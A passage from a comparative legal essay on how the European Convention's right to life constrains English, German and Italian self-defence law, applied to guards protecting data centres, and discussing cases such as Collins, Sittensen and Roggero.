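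The duty to act on known threats comes from *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998). In 1988 a London schoolteacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot the boy's father dead and wounded the boy. The Court held that the police must take reasonable steps if they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life from someone else's criminal acts. It found no breach because the police did not have enough reason to see such a risk. The Court has since extended the duty to unidentified members of the public in a few situations, including the release of violent prisoners and a suspected terrorist attack. If police learned that an armed gang was about to raid a data centre, they might therefore have to protect the guards.

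The authorities must also control who has guns, even when nobody has made a specific threat. On Friday 19 September 2008, police in Kauhajoki, Finland, watched internet videos of a 22-year-old student firing a weapon at a shooting range. He had also joined an online group about the Columbine school massacre, and several officers suspected that he might attack a school. They got permission to seize his gun but could not find him. On Monday a senior officer interviewed him for about fifteen minutes, gave him a warning and let him keep the gun. The next morning he killed ten people at his vocational college and then himself.

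In *Case of Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights held that the police had not owed the student's victims personal protection, because what the police knew did not point to a real and immediate risk. Finland had nevertheless breached Article 2 by leaving the student with his gun. The misuse of guns is so dangerous that the authorities have a "special duty of diligence" over them, and the student's posts had cast doubt on his fitness to own one. A state that licenses armed guards should therefore be ready to disarm a guard who posts fantasies about shooting burglars, even if the guard has not threatened anybody in particular. The Court also found a breach of the positive obligation in *Case of Svrtan v. Croatia* (2024), where someone had accidentally shot a twelve-year-old boy.

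These duties are looser than the rule on force by state agents. In *Ribcheva*, a man who had barricaded himself in his flat with four hunting guns shot dead a member of a Bulgarian anti-terrorist squad that had come to arrest him in March 2014. The authorities had done too little reconnaissance and had underestimated how far he was prepared to resist, but the Court held that they had still taken reasonable steps to protect the officer. It said the standard could not be "as stringent as that of strict necessity", because a positive obligation must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. States also have a margin of appreciation, meaning some freedom to choose how they comply. Bulgaria did breach the duty to investigate, because it kept two internal reports on the operation from the officer's family for years.

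*Ribcheva* was about a state protecting its own officer, and nobody challenged Bulgaria's criminal law. But the Court's reasons apply to positive obligations generally, so they also help a state whose law on private guards is being challenged. The Court added that heavier weapons may protect officers while endangering the people they face. A regulator deciding whether data-centre guards may carry guns has to make the same trade-off.

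### The headlock

At about 3 a.m. on 15 December 2013, Denby Collins, who was 39, walked through the unlocked front door of a house and went upstairs. The householder's son found him and chased him down to the living room, where the householder, whom the High Court called B, had fallen asleep in front of the television. B was a 51-year-old builder who weighed about 98 kilograms and had drunk a lot. He forced Collins to the floor in a headlock. When asked who he was, Collins said that he was Fred West, a serial killer, and that he had come to see the Queen. He was holding the car keys of B's wife, and the police later found her phone in his pocket.

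B held Collins face down for about six minutes. B's wife called the police, and on the recording B shouts that he will kill Collins and threatens to break his neck. At least two people in the house voiced concern about Collins, the first about two minutes before the police arrived. The officers handcuffed Collins and then noticed that his face was purple and he was not breathing. Paramedics restored his breathing, but he did not come out of the coma.

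The Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most prosecutions in England, decided not to charge B. Its reviewing lawyer accepted that the headlock had caused the coma. But he thought a jury would hear the threats as a panicked plea for the police to hurry, and would find that B had acted at least partly in self-defence. On his reading of the law, the jury would then have to acquit B unless the prosecution proved that the force was grossly disproportionate.

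The lawyer took that phrase from section 76 of the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008. Force used in self-defence must be reasonable on the facts as the defender honestly believed them to be, and under section 76 disproportionate force is not reasonable. In 2013 Parliament relaxed this rule for householders, for whom the section automatically excludes only "grossly disproportionate" force. Collins's father, acting for him, dropped a challenge to the decision not to prosecute and asked the court to declare the householder rule incompatible with Article 2.

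### Two questions for the jury

Sir Brian Leveson, who gave the main judgment, held that the prosecution lawyer had misread the Act. Grossly disproportionate force by a householder is never reasonable, but it does not follow that all lesser force is. If the householder genuinely believed that force was necessary in self-defence, a jury must answer two questions:

1. Was the force grossly disproportionate in the circumstances as the householder believed them to be? If so, the defence fails.
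2. If not, was the force nevertheless reasonable in those circumstances? The householder has a defence only if it was.

Leveson gave the example of a householder who could have retreated but stood their ground. A jury might think that disproportionate and still find it reasonable in the person's own home, but it could not do so if the same thing happened in the street. B remained free from prosecution because the family had dropped their challenge to the decision not to prosecute. The Court of Appeal adopted the same reading of the Act in *R v Ray* (2017).

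### Why the law was compatible with Article 2

B was a private person, so the High Court asked only whether English criminal law effectively deterred people from harming intruders. It held that a state's legal framework must contain reasonable safeguards but need not meet the test of absolute necessity in Article 2(2). A householder who kills an intruder can face charges of murder or manslaughter like anyone else, and a jury decides whether the force was reasonable. Leveson added that Strasbourg had accepted the English standard of reasonableness even for soldiers and police officers, in cases such as *McCann* and *Bubbins*, so a small adjustment for householders could hardly breach the looser duty that applies to private force.

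The court reasoned too broadly when it relied on *Makaratzis* to treat a state's legal framework as exempt from Article 2(2) even where state agents use the force. In *Nachova*, the Grand Chamber had already faulted Bulgaria's firearms regulation for letting military police shoot people when there was no need to. This does not undermine the result in *Collins*, which concerned a private person, and *Ribcheva* later confirmed that positive obligations have a looser standard. But it would matter if the government relied on *Collins* to defend its rules for armed police at a data centre.

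The government had also argued that states have a wide margin of appreciation over self-defence. Leveson thought this argument had merit but declined to decide the case on it, because he had no evidence about how other European countries treat householders.

### The criticism and the reply

Jennifer Collins and Andrew Ashworth (2016), in *Householders, Self-Defence and the Right to Life*, argued that the ruling relies too heavily on the word "reasonable". The common law had treated proportionality as a separate limit. A Royal Commission observed in 1879 that without such a limit, people might claim a right to shoot an attacker who threatened to pull their hair. After the ruling, a jury that finds a householder's force disproportionate must still decide, with little guidance, whether it was reasonable. Collins and Ashworth thought the court should at least have referred directly to the level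 of the threat, since the intruder has the same right to life as the householder.

Collins and Ashworth also doubted that the Strasbourg court had consistently accepted the English test, which excuses honest but unreasonable mistakes. In later judgments, the court had repeated the words "for good reasons" from *McCann* but sometimes seemed to consider only whether the belief was honest. They concluded that if good reasons were a separate requirement, English law was incompatible with Article 2.

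The Grand Chamber answered this second objection in favour of the English test in *Armani Da Silva*, ten weeks after the High Court's ruling. According to Law Gazette's *Armani Da Silva v United Kingdom (App. No. 5878/08)* (2016), the Court also noted that it does not fault a national law merely for different wording if the national courts can resolve the difference by interpretation. A note in the *Columbia Human Rights Law Review*, *The Police Are Innocent as Long as* (2018), still described the requirements of English self-defence as "oddly lenient" compared with other defences to homicide.

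*Armani Da Silva* does less to answer the objection about proportionality, because the judgment was mostly about mistaken beliefs, while the householder rule concerns the amount of force. Leveson answered that the force must always be reasonable, and that people defending themselves cannot measure it exactly. That is probably enough for Article 2, which requires only reasonable safeguards here. But it gives juries less help than the critics wanted, and his suggestion that force which goes "completely over the top" is on its face grossly disproportionate adds little.

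### Why a guard is not a householder

The householder rule applies only if the person used force in a dwelling or in accommodation for the armed forces, was not a trespasser there, and believed that the other person was trespassing. The Act extends it to some workplaces joined to a home, such as a shop whose owner lives upstairs. A server hall is not a dwelling, so a guard there is subject to the ordinary rule, under which force that a jury finds disproportionate cannot be reasonable.

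The rule also covers only self-defence, including defence of another person, so even in a house it does not help somebody who uses force purely to save property. The prosecution lawyer in *Collins* therefore had to conclude that B had been defending himself and not just recovering his wife's car keys. A guard who tackled a thief only to get a drive back would fail this condition as well.

A jury may also expect more of a guard than of a householder. In *Webster*, a 2014 case that Collins's lawyers relied on, two bouncers restrained a man who died, and one of them held him in a headlock for eight minutes while they waited for the police. The court ordered prosecutors to reconsider their decision not to bring charges, because they had not properly considered a police sergeant's evidence that headlocks were "inherently very dangerous". In *Collins*, Leveson distinguished the case partly because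 restraining people is a bouncer's job, and a householder lacks that experience. The prosecutors in *Webster* reconsidered and still brought no charges, so the distinction does not mean that a guard will be convicted. But a data-centre guard trained in restraint is in this respect closer to the bouncers than to B.

### English defences for protecting property

Other English defences do apply to a guard who tries to stop a theft. The common law allows reasonable force to defend property, and section 3 of the Criminal Law Act 1967 allows it to prevent crime or to make a lawful arrest. Under section 24A of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a private person may arrest someone whom they reasonably suspect of committing an indictable offence, such as theft or burglary. The guard must reasonably believe that the arrest is necessary, for example to stop the suspect making off before the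 police can take over. It must also appear impracticable for the police to make the arrest instead. If the offence is already over, the guard has this power only if someone actually committed one.

English law therefore recognises two reasons for using force that Article 2 omits, property and crime prevention. The test in section 76 applies to both, so the guard's honest belief about the facts counts, but disproportionate force is never reasonable. No fixed rule bars lethal force to protect property, but a guard who killed an unarmed thief to save a server would find it very hard to persuade a jury that the force was proportionate. Tony Martin, a Norfolk farmer who shot two burglars in 1999 and killed one of them, aged 16, claimed self-defence, but a jury convicted him of murder. The Court of Appeal later reduced this to manslaughter because of his mental state, not because his force was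 reasonable.

This difference from the Convention probably does not put the United Kingdom in breach when the guard is private. Prosecutors can charge the guard with murder or manslaughter, and a jury has to consider whether the force was proportionate, so the law still deters killing. The United Kingdom's position would be weaker if a judge told a jury that the value of stolen model weights could by itself make a fatal shot reasonable.

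A guard has more latitude if the thief sues. Section 329 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 restricts claims by people convicted of an imprisonable offence committed on the same occasion. The guard has a defence if, among other conditions, the force was not grossly disproportionate. The defence covers force that the defendant believed necessary to protect or recover property, and it is not limited to homes. It does not protect against prosecution.

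### Deaths from restraint

Private guards in Britain do not normally carry guns, so they are more likely to kill somebody by holding them down than by shooting them. In recent judgments, the Strasbourg court has treated face-down (prone) restraint as potentially life-threatening even if nobody presses on the person's back.

The latest is *Case of S.T. v. the Czech Republic*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided on 16 July 2026. In June 2021 three police officers went to a street in Teplice where a Roma man, S.T., had been fighting and hitting a car. He was intoxicated and bleeding from the mouth, and he attacked one of the officers. They put him on his stomach and handcuffed him behind his back within about half a minute. They kept him face down for more than eleven minutes in all, until an ambulance came, and an officer knelt on him for over four of those minutes. The paramedics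 found no pulse.

Czech medical experts blamed methamphetamine and found no causal link with the restraint. The Court doubted this conclusion but did not need to reject it. It held that the restraint had at least put S.T. at imminent risk of death or serious harm, and that a family does not have to prove that the person would otherwise have survived. The Czech Republic had breached Article 2 because it had not given its police clear instructions or adequate training on the prone position, and because the officers had failed to monitor S.T.'s condition. None had checked his vital signs, and the kneeling officer could not see his face. The Court accepted that putting him on his stomach might have been justified at first, but it found the continued force disproportionate under Article 3 because he was handcuffed and had calmed down.

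The camera evidence also counted against the state. One officer had not switched on his body camera and said he had not had time. The Court found this unconvincing and was prepared to accept that his colleague had also knelt on the neck area, which the government denied. The Court relied partly on a bystander's video, and a court may have to do the same if guards fail to record a restraint or lose the recording.

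The other cases are similar. In *Kalkan v. Denmark* (2025), prison officers held a violent 23-year-old prisoner in a face-down leg lock for about thirteen minutes, and he had a heart attack and later died. The officers knew not to press on his back, but two of them told a court they had no other training on the risks of the position. The Court found a breach because Denmark had not given the officers clear instructions or proper training. In *Magherini and Others v. Italy*, the Court found it "particularly striking" that officers had kept a man prone after he stopped moving and talking. In *T.V. v. Croatia* (2024), police used pepper spray and prolonged prone restraint on a mentally ill man who was resisting only passively.

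These cases concerned state agents, who had people under their control and owed them medical care. A state is not responsible in the same way when a company guard restrains someone. But the Court based its decisions in *S.T.* and *Kalkan* largely on poor instructions and training, and instructions and training are part of the framework that a state must also provide for private activities that endanger life. A state that licenses guards to detain thieves would be unwise to leave restraint out of their compulsory training. The Czech police guidance of 2022 would be a reasonable starting point. It forbids keeping a person face down with their hands cuffed behind their back except in very exceptional circumstances, when officers must watch closely for trouble breathing or loss of consciousness.

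## Germany: self-defence law that covers property

Section 32 of the German Criminal Code allows anyone to use the force needed to stop an unlawful attack, and theft counts as an attack. German courts usually do not ask whether that force was proportionate. English law also lets a guard use force to protect property, but a jury that finds the force disproportionate must reject the defence. Most German criminal lawyers accept that a private person may even kill a thief if nothing less would save the goods. Bülte (2016), in *Zur Verhältnismäßigkeit der Notwehr und Art. 103 Abs. 2 GG als Schranken-Schranke*, describes the German right of self-defence as so far-reaching that it is probably unique in the world.

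### What section 32 requires

The attack must be present and unlawful, and the defence must be necessary to stop it. *Die Notwehr (Teil 1)*, Hefendehl's lecture notes from the University of Freiburg, defines an attack as any harm that human conduct threatens to an interest the law protects for individuals. These interests include ownership as well as life and health. The defence is necessary if it can end or at least hinder the attack and no milder means would work as reliably. Courts judge this as a sensible observer would have at the time. Defenders do not have to run away or rely on a method that may well fail, but they must leave the matter to the police if the police can arrive in time.

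A defender who uses a gun must normally threaten to shoot first, for example with a warning shot. If that fails, they must aim where a bullet is less likely to kill, such as the legs. They may kill only as a last resort. Courts allow a defender to skip steps when there is no time for them, as when the attacker is already pointing a gun.

Section 32 does not require the court to weigh the thing saved against the harm done to the attacker. Lawyers usually explain this by saying that defenders protect the legal order as well as their own interests. Bülte traces the idea to the nineteenth-century jurist Berner, who wrote in 1848 that it would be wrong if right had to give way to wrong. The 1851 Prussian code contained no proportionality test, and a 1927 draft that would have introduced a limited one failed.

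### A thief who is getting away

A guard will often have a chance to shoot only once the thief is leaving. Under German law the attack may still be present then, because an attack that is a crime continues until the crime is "materially" complete, which is later than the point at which the thief becomes guilty of it. A thief who has picked up a server has already committed theft, but the attack on the owner's property continues until the thief has got the server safely away. Section 32 no longer applies after that, for example if a guard recognises the thief in the street a week later.

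In *Grenzüberschreitende Rachegelüste*, a model answer to a student assignment at Göttingen, Penkuhn (2016) applies this to a stolen car. A man breaks into his neighbour's luxury car and drives off. A passer-by fires a pistol into the air and then at the car, accepting that he might kill the driver. Penkuhn concludes that the passer-by acted lawfully, treating the attack as still present because the driver is keeping the car from its owner. This analysis depends on whether the owner could still get the car back, whereas the Strasbourg court in *Toubache* asked whether the departing driver endangered anyone.

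### Trivial attacks and gross disproportion

The defence must also be *geboten*, roughly "called for", a word parliament restored to the provision in 1975. Courts and scholars use it to restrict self-defence in a few types of case. Hefendehl, in *Die Notwehr (Teil 2)*, gives queue-jumping and shoving in a crowd as examples of attacks too trivial for the full right. The right is also narrower against children, against people plainly acting by mistake, and for defenders who provoked the attack.

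Gross disproportion is the most important limit for theft, but it is a narrow exception. The standard example is a paralysed garden owner who fires an air rifle at a boy eating cherries in her tree. Hefendehl thinks the exception probably no longer applies when a defender severely injures someone to save about €50, and he warns that widening it would bring in the weighing of interests that section 32 leaves out. Penkuhn saw no gross disproportion in risking a driver's life for a luxury car. On that approach, a rack of AI chips would easily be valuable enough to defend at the same risk to life.

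The Munich regional court went further in a ruling published in 1988. It held that firing life-threatening shots at a thief running off with a radio was grossly disproportionate, because a radio, unlike a life, can be replaced. Bülte finds this plausible but reports that other scholars reacted almost with outrage.

Bülte tests the prevailing view with an invented case. A trafficker has forced a woman into prostitution. She escapes and takes a large sum of his money to start a new life, and he aims a gun at her to stop her leaving with it. Bülte argues that under the usual rules she is committing theft, and the trafficker may shoot her if that is the only way to keep his money. He also points out that a court cannot find a gross disproportion without comparing the two interests. This is a good reply to the claim that self-defence excludes weighing interests in principle, since German courts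 already weigh them in extreme cases.

### The man at the window

Heinrich (2024), a worksheet by a Tübingen law professor, sets out a standard teaching example. A man with impaired mobility sees from his flat that two people are about to break into his parked car. He shouts at them several times, but they laugh, and they carry on even after he fires a warning shot. Seeing no other way to save the car, he aims at the legs of one of them. He is a bad shot, and he kills the thief, having known and accepted that he might.

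Knowingly accepting a risk of death is enough for manslaughter in German law, so the man is guilty unless he has a defence. The attack was present because the thieves were about to break in. He had escalated in the required order, and he could not go down and confront them. Section 32 requires the defensive act to be necessary, not its result, so the death does not count against him if the shot at the legs was the mildest effective means. A car is also too valuable to fall under the exception for trivial property. Under section 32 alone, he would be acquitted.

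If a police officer had fired the same shot, Germany would almost certainly have breached Article 2 under the rule in *Nachova*, because the thieves threatened nobody.

### The Sittensen case

On 13 December 2010 five masked robbers attacked a pensioner at his home in Sittensen, Lower Saxony. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest criminal court, set out the facts in its appeal judgment, BGH (2015). Three of the robbers threw the man to the ground when he went out to feed his dog, then dragged him inside. He let them lead him to a chair in which he had hidden a loaded pistol. Two of them held him by the arms, put an imitation pistol to his head and choked him with a scarf while the others searched the house.

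The robbers then accidentally set off the burglar alarm, panicked and squeezed out one by one through a terrace door that opened only partway. The pensioner took his pistol and followed. He thought he heard a shot, although nobody had fired. He fired four times without warning, at body height, from four to five metres away. The third bullet hit a 16-year-old in the back and killed him. The boy had the pensioner's wallet, with more than €2,000 in it, but the pensioner did not know that.

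The boy's family spent years pressing for a trial, according to The Local's *Shooter, 81, avoids jail for killing teen burglar* (2014). The prosecution and the defence both asked the regional court in Stade for an acquittal, but on 27 October 2014 it convicted the pensioner, then 81, of manslaughter and gave him a suspended sentence of nine months. The other robbers received prison sentences of between three and a half and four years. The defendant appealed, as did the prosecution on his behalf, but the BGH upheld the conviction on 27 October 2015.

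It considered three interests that he might have been defending:

- **His life.** He feared for it, but he knew that the robbers were fleeing and were not about to attack again. He fired to make clear that they should not come back.
- **His property.** He thought that they had taken nothing, so he was not trying to recover anything. In any case he should have aimed at their legs.
- **His home.** People may defend their homes by harsh means, but these intruders were already leaving, so shooting them was grossly disproportionate.

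Section 33 of the code excuses people who exceed the limits of self-defence out of confusion, fear or fright. It did not help him either, because it requires a real attack, and the attack on his life was over.

The conviction shows that German courts punish people who shoot fleeing robbers, but the reasoning on property gives robbers less protection than the result suggests. The BGH said the pensioner did not know about the situation that entitled him to self-defence, which implies that the boy's escape with the wallet was still a present attack. It did not say that €2,000 was too little to justify shooting at someone. If the pensioner had seen the boy take the wallet, shouted a warning and aimed at his legs, he might have gone free even if the boy had died.

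### What German scholars make of Article 2

The BGH decided the case without mentioning Article 2. Scholars have debated since at least the 1950s whether the Article limits section 32, and they take three main positions.

Frister holds that killing someone to defend property is never lawful, as do Perron and Eisele in a leading commentary on the criminal code. On this view, Article 2 binds private people directly. As Heinrich sets out the argument, the Convention became part of German law by statute, and neither its text nor its history limits it to relations between state and citizen. Article 13 requires a remedy for violations even where officials committed them, which seems to assume that private people can commit them too. Supporters also find it inconsistent to let private people use force that police officers may not use.

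The Convention's text gives little support to the view that Article 2 binds private people. Article 1 places the Convention's duties on states, and the exception in Article 2 for carrying out a death sentence makes sense only for a state. The words in Article 13 more naturally mean that officials cannot use their position as an excuse. However, one common objection to the view no longer holds. Critics used to say that if Article 2 applied to private people, they could kill a thief to make an arrest but not to prevent the theft. Since *Nachova*, Article 2 does not allow anyone to kill a harmless thief to make an arrest.

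Roxin and Greco accept that Article 2 matters here but think it bars only intentional killing. They rely on its first paragraph, which says that nobody shall be deprived of life "intentionally". German law distinguishes between wanting a death and accepting the risk of one. People who shoot to save property usually want to stop the thief rather than kill him, so on this reading most of them, including the man at the window, would fall outside the ban.

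This reading is hard to reconcile with *McCann*, where the Court treated the second paragraph of Article 2 as mainly about unintended deaths, or with *Nachova*, where the officer said he had aimed low. Penkuhn adds that the German translation is not an official text, so a technical German concept of intent cannot determine what the English and French words mean. The state's duty to protect life by law is also not limited to intentional killing.

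The prevailing view, held by Fischer, Rengier, Erb and Heinrich, is that Article 2 binds only the state and leaves private self-defence unchanged. *Übersicht*, a Freiburg teaching outline by Kunovic, Wache and Degen from the winter of 2025–26, still describes this view as clearly dominant in German scholarship. Its supporters rely on the drafting history and the text's references to state action. They also argue that the state can fairly face stricter limits than a private person because it has many milder means available.

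The prevailing view fits the Strasbourg case law insofar as neither treats an ordinary private killing as an act of the state. But it goes too far if it means that Article 2 has no bearing on section 32. Article 2 still requires Germany to have laws that protect life against private people, and section 32 helps determine how well it does so.

### Whether section 32 protects life well enough

Penkuhn accepts that the state's positive obligation gives Article 2 an indirect effect between private people, but concludes that the passer-by may shoot at the car thief. He argues that a thief could otherwise block the owner's only effective defence by invoking the right to life, and that the Convention cannot have been meant to favour the wrongdoer in this way. He therefore reads Article 2 as forbidding such a killing only if the defender had another means of defence.

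Penkuhn's concern for the victim of the theft is reasonable, but the test is too weak. Like the Amiens court in *Toubache*, Penkuhn treats the lack of any other means as enough to justify lethal force. The Strasbourg court holds private force to a looser standard than state force, but it has never said that a life may be taken whenever that is the only way to keep an object.

A related dispute concerns the fundamental rights in the German constitution. Engländer argues that a state does not take part in an act merely by permitting it, because otherwise it would take part in every lawful act. Schwabe, in *Notwehrbefugnis und Grundrechte*, replies that he is concerned only with permission to damage interests that fundamental rights protect. Suppose the law raises the amount of pollution a factory may send onto its neighbour's land from 50 units to 70. The neighbour's complaint is then about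 the state's act of changing the law, not a failure to help. Schwabe sees permission to shoot an attacker in the same way.

If the Strasbourg court accepted that argument, it might examine section 32 much more strictly than the English High Court examined the householder rule in *Collins*, but it would more probably follow *Ribcheva* and ask whether German law contains reasonable safeguards. Germany could point to its law of manslaughter, the requirement to escalate in stages, the exception for gross disproportion and the conviction in Sittensen. The thief's family would answer that English law always requires proportionate force outside the home, while German law generally does not. They could add that even the prosecutors in Sittensen had wanted an acquittal.

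Section 32 as a whole would probably survive such a challenge. Germany would find it much harder to defend an acquittal in a case like that of the man at the window, because the German court would have accepted killing a person to save a car. The Strasbourg court does not appear to have ruled on a private killing to save property under section 32. The Strasbourg judgments cited in Hefendehl's notes on self-defence concern torture. They include the case of Gäfgen, a kidnapper whom Frankfurt police threatened with torture to find the boy he had abducted.

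### Pressure for a narrower rule

German courts could avoid the problem by reading *geboten* to exclude killing for property. Bülte discusses the main obstacle, Article 103(2) of the constitution, which forbids punishment without a clear legal basis. A court that narrows a defence more than its wording supports could convict someone who relied on what the statute appeared to allow. But he argues that a state bound by proportionality cannot authorise citizens to enforce the law in ways the state itself may not.

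Swiss law shows that a narrower rule is workable. Swiss lawyers also often say that right need not yield to wrong, but their code requires a defence "appropriate to the circumstances". According to Bommer (2023), in *Das deutsche Notwehrrecht*, Swiss courts would not accept killing or seriously injuring someone to save property. The most they have tolerated is a minor injury to a thief who had snatched a case containing two years of a man's earnings, which the man could not have insured. The man, an excellent shot, brought the thief down with a bullet that grazed his lower leg.

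Bommer also examines a proposed redraft of section 32 that would bring German law much closer to this. It would keep a broad right to defend life, bodily integrity and sexual self-determination, but would rule out a defence of property whose serious consequences were out of proportion to the threatened loss. That would remove most of the conflict with Article 2, though Bommer thinks the German rule would still be slightly wider than the Swiss one.

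### Private guards and police

Section 32 covers the defence of "another" as well as oneself, and "another" can be a company. A private guard may therefore defend an employer's servers on the same terms as anyone else. Hefendehl gives the example of someone stopping the theft of a computer owned by a German state. Guards must leave the defence to the police when officers are present or can arrive in time, so a guard who watched a slow burglary on camera without calling them would struggle to show that shooting was necessary. The rule on escalation also applies to automatic devices such as electric fences, which must increase their force in stages and never use more than the intrusion requires.

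The owner must also consent to the defence, or be likely to. Most scholars think that nobody may defend property against its owner's known wishes. If a data centre's written orders forbade guards to shoot to protect equipment, a guard who did so could probably not rely on section 32 to justify it, though guards could still defend people. Such orders give companies a simple way to rule out the most dangerous use of the section without waiting for parliament to change the law.

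Scholars disagree about whether police officers on duty may rely on section 32, because police law is stricter. In Baden-Württemberg, for example, police law allows an officer to fire a shot that is almost certain to kill only if nothing else will avert a present danger of death or serious injury. Jakobs, and Rönnau and Hohn, would exclude section 32 for officers on duty because it would let them avoid such rules. Zieschang would allow officers to use it to defend themselves but not other people. Erb proposes a compromise under which section 32 protects the officer from a criminal conviction, but the shot remains unlawful under police law and can lead to disciplinary action.

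Erb's solution is fair to an officer who made a hard decision in seconds, but an acquittal under section 32 would not excuse the state before the Strasbourg court for the killing of an unarmed thief. The same applies to civilian guards at barracks when they use their statutory powers.

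## Italy: shooting robbers at business premises

Italian law always requires self-defence to be proportionate, whereas German law rarely does. But article 52 of the Italian Criminal Code makes courts presume proportionality when someone uses a weapon against an intruder in a home or business. The presumption can cover the defence of goods as well as people, so the text of article 52 comes closer than any other national self-defence law to describing a data-centre guard's situation. Italian judges have read it much more narrowly than its wording suggests, partly because of Article 2 of the Convention.

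### What article 52 presumes

Under the ordinary rule in the first paragraph of article 52, people escape punishment if they had to defend their own or someone else's right against a present danger of unlawful harm and the defence was proportionate to that harm. The rule can apply to theft because ownership is a right, but a judge would normally find killing someone disproportionate to the loss of goods.

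A law of February 2006 added two paragraphs. The second paragraph, which the state police magazine Polizia Moderna quotes, presumes proportionality on these conditions:

- the intruder has entered a home, or stayed in it, against the will of whoever may exclude them;
- the defender is lawfully present;
- the defender uses a lawfully held weapon or another suitable means;
- the defender's aim is to protect their own or another person's safety, or their own or another person's goods.

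If the aim is to protect goods, the intruder must also not have desisted, and there must be a "danger of aggression". The third paragraph extends the presumption to any place where someone carries on a commercial, professional or business activity. Rossi (2021) observes in *La legittima difesa domiciliare all’esame di vent’anni di giurisprudenza di legittimità*, a study of twenty years of rulings, that such an extension is hard to find elsewhere in Europe. France, Belgium and Spain, for example, give special weight to the home but not to the workplace.

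A data centre is a place of business, and a guard with a licensed pistol is lawfully there and may defend an employer's goods. How much the presumption helps the guard therefore depends on what "danger of aggression" means. The courts take it to mean danger to people. The words would add nothing if they meant danger to goods, because a thief who has not desisted always endangers the goods. One senator said in the 2004 parliamentary debates that the courts' reading was obvious, and *Legittima difesa nel domicilio*, an Italian law paper, describes it as undisputed. The presumption therefore does not cover shooting thieves who take a drive without threatening anyone, whatever the drive is worth.

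The wording still conflicts with Article 2 where the danger to people is slight. The presumption is absolute, so once its conditions are met, a judge may not consider whether a fatal shot was disproportionate, even if the robber was likely to do no more than shove someone. Italian courts have avoided such results by insisting on a present danger and a need for force, which the law does not presume.

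### The 2019 reform and the Court of Cassation

In April 2019 parliament went further by inserting the word "always" into the second paragraph, so that proportionality "always" exists when the conditions are met. It also added a fourth paragraph, under which people "always" act in self-defence if they repel an intruder who uses violence or threatens to use weapons or other physical coercion. It changed article 55 to excuse people who negligently exceed the limits of self-defence at home or at work because the danger has seriously disturbed them or because the circumstances hamper their defence.

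Read literally, the fourth paragraph presumes the whole defence, including the need for force. Scholars objected that this would breach the Italian constitution and Article 2 of the Convention. Italy's Court of Cassation, its highest criminal court, avoided the conflict in judgment no. 13191 of 2020. As Rossi explains, it reasoned in two steps:

1. The courts already treated the presumption of proportionality as absolute, so the word "always" could not strengthen it.
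2. The fourth paragraph refers back to the cases in the second and third paragraphs. It therefore takes over their content, which is a presumption of proportionality and nothing else.

A defender must still prove a present danger and the need for force. Later judgments have followed this reading. In December 2025 the Court of Cassation upheld the conviction of a woman in Catania who stabbed her neighbour to death during a long-running dispute. Difonte's *La legittima difesa domiciliare e i limiti della presunzione di proporzionalità* (2026) reports that the court said the reform had not created a general licence to use force in the home. An intrusion alone does not justify force, and the judge must establish the danger on the facts of each case.

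The Court of Cassation may have gone further than Strasbourg would have required, since a state's law on private force needs only reasonable safeguards. Its approach leaves the reform's fourth paragraph with little effect. Rossi welcomes the court's aim but calls the result disheartening, because the paragraph now only repeats the 2006 rule and adds a condition about violence.

### Three shootings and thefts at work

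Three cases in Rossi's study suggest how the rules work at business premises. In the first, two men in helmets rode up to a petrol station on a scooter, and one of them threatened the owner's nephew with a gun to get the takings. The owner came out of his booth and fired three shots, hitting the robber twice. The gun turned out to be a toy with its red marking removed. In 2008 the Court of Cassation accepted the owner's defence and relied on the presumption. Rossi thinks he would have succeeded without it, because he was protecting his nephew's life. The appeal court had already cleared him under the old law.

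In the second case, a burglar alarm woke a shopkeeper who lived above his shop. He took a lawfully held rifle into the street and fired into the air, then at the thieves' car, and then at the shop window and the thieves as they came out. In 2020 the court held that none of the special rules applied, because he was standing on a public road. A guard who followed thieves out of the gate before firing would probably lose the presumption for the same reason.

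In the third case, the thieves used no violence. Two men walked into a workshop like ordinary customers and threw goods over the fence. The court held that the fourth paragraph did not apply. It would also not apply to thieves who entered a server hall with a stolen pass.

### Mario Roggero

Mario Roggero ran a jewellery shop in Gallo, a hamlet of Grinzane Cavour in north-western Italy. Robbers had broken his nose in an earlier robbery, according to a sympathetic article in La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana. On the afternoon of 28 April 2021 three men burst into the shop, threatened his wife and daughter, took jewellery and left for their car.

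Security cameras recorded what followed. According to the trial court's reasons, reported in Cuneodice's *Ecco perché i giudici hanno condannato Mario Roggero*, Roggero took a pistol from a drawer under the till when the robbery was over. He left by the back door at least four seconds after the robbers, chased them and fired several shots in quick succession, at body height and from close range. Giuseppe Mazzarino, 58, and Andrea Spinelli, 44, died. The third man, Alessandro Modica, escaped with a leg wound, and police arrested him a few hours later.

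Roggero told the court he fired because he believed the robbers had taken his wife (Cuneodice's *Processo Roggero, parla il gioielliere*). His lawyer compared the case to the death of Luciano Re Cecconi, a footballer who pretended to rob a Rome jeweller's shop as a joke in 1977. The jeweller shot him dead and was acquitted. The comparison was sensible because Italian law, like English law, can excuse someone who mistakenly believes that a person is in danger. If the judges had believed Roggero, the case would have concerned the defence of his wife rather than his jewellery.

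The judges of the Court of Assize in Asti did not believe Roggero, and on 4 December 2023 they sentenced him to 17 years in prison for two murders and an attempted murder. The prosecutor had asked for 14 years and told the court that the video showed "an execution" (Blitz quotidiano). The judges found that Roggero had been angry but not mentally impaired. The appeal court in Turin reduced the sentence to 14 years and nine months, but agreed that the robbers had left the shop and were no longer a danger. On 15 July 2026 the Court of Cassation dismissed his final appeal.

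The court published its reasons on 17 November 2026. According to Libero Quotidiano's *Roggero, “deliberata aggressione”* (2026), it held that the danger to Roggero's family had passed and that he had clearly been able to see this. That ruled out both actual self-defence and an honest mistake. The court also relied on interviews in which he had said that shooting was the only way to stop the robbers and bring them to justice. His claim resembles the argument about arrest that the Strasbourg court rejected in *Nachova*. LaPresse's *Caso Roggero, Cassazione* (2026) quotes the court's finding that he had not misjudged the danger through carelessness, but had chosen a "deliberate aggression". The 2019 excuse for negligent excess therefore could not apply either.

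Roggero's sentence is far heavier than the nine-month suspended sentence in the Sittensen case. But he killed two men, and the pensioner in that case thought he had heard a shot.

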